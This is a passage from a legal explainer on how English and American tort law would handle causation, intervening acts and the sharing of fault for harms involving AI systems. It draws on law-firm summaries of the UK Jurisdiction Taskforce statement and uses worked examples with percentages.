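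A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury, though data theft can produce similar facts. Suppose the same customer's bank details are stolen from five careless companies and a fraudster uses them, but nobody can tell which theft supplied the details.

Courts also apply the exception narrowly. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes how claims over Covid infections in care homes failed. The judge refused to treat a contribution to the risk as a contribution to the harm, and *Fairchild* applies only where current science makes proof inherently impossible. An AI developer could argue that proof is possible because an expert only has to run the model again.

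A separate rule, material contribution to damage, covers causes that combine. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce added this rule to its final statement and saw no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. The plants carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold.

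If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant already counts as a cause under the ordinary "but for" test, because the harm would not have happened without its waste. The material contribution rule matters more when there is a third plant. Suppose the river can absorb ten tonnes of waste and each plant discharges six. No plant could have caused the harm alone, and the harm would still have happened if any one of them had discharged nothing. All three would escape liability under the ordinary test but could be liable under material contribution.

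This rule could matter if a person's mental illness worsened through conversations with several chatbots. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) reports that a defendant can be liable for the whole of an injury that cannot be divided, even if it might have happened anyway. But the claimant must first prove that this kind of exposure can cause this kind of injury. In a 2025 case about a suicide, the Court of Appeal stressed that the rule has narrow limits and does not replace the "but for" test, according to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025). The rule does little to help the hacked retailer's customers, because the missing scan either let the thieves in or made no difference.

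### Crimes and choices that come in between

Even when the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, someone else's later decision may break the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers and deployers to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing. They are similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse that they could and should have prevented. A claim is harder to establish when the system has a more general purpose.

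A&O Shearman doubts that AI developers are comparable to knife manufacturers, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. Developers can also often monitor and block their users, while knife manufacturers can't. A developer's strongest argument is therefore that it had no practical way to stop a criminal from misusing the model, for example because the criminal had downloaded it and run it on a private computer.

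The thieves' crime is a weak defense for the retailer, since theft is exactly what its security should have prevented. American courts usually reach the same result through the doctrine of proximate cause.

A similar principle can apply to suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk hanged himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his decision did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against that very act. The case would be harder to apply to a chatbot company that had no warning that a user was at risk.

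An AI agent's own decision is less likely to break the chain of causation. Mandagere says the taskforce compares autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not relieve the responsible adult of liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system could do and how closely people supervised it.

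### Dividing the fault

In England, a claimant can usually recover the whole of an indivisible loss from any party liable for it. That party can then seek a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. An NHS trust that compensates a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool could therefore claim against the developer, though their contract may limit what the trust recovers.

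A court can also reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Pinsent Masons adds the examples of users who ignore instructions or don't step in when errors first appear. Courts are less likely to blame a private user than a business. In *Reeves*, the House of Lords halved the damages because the prisoner had been of sound mind.

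American juries often divide fault by percentage. In the 2025 Tesla trial, the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, before punitive damages.

How much a hacking victim recovers depends heavily on how a state treats the thief's share of the fault. Suppose a customer loses $1 million after a retailer's AI agent lets a thief in. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the thief, 30 percent to the retailer, 15 percent to the agent's developer and 5 percent to the customer, who ignored a warning. If each party pays only its own share, the retailer owes $300,000 and the customer will probably never collect the thief's half. If the retailer and developer are each liable for the whole loss apart from the customer's share, the customer could collect $950,000 from the retailer, which would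 then have to seek the others' shares from them.

Under the middle course in the American Law Institute's restatement on dividing liability, a defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong bears the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If that rule applied only to the retailer, the retailer would owe $800,000 and the developer $150,000.
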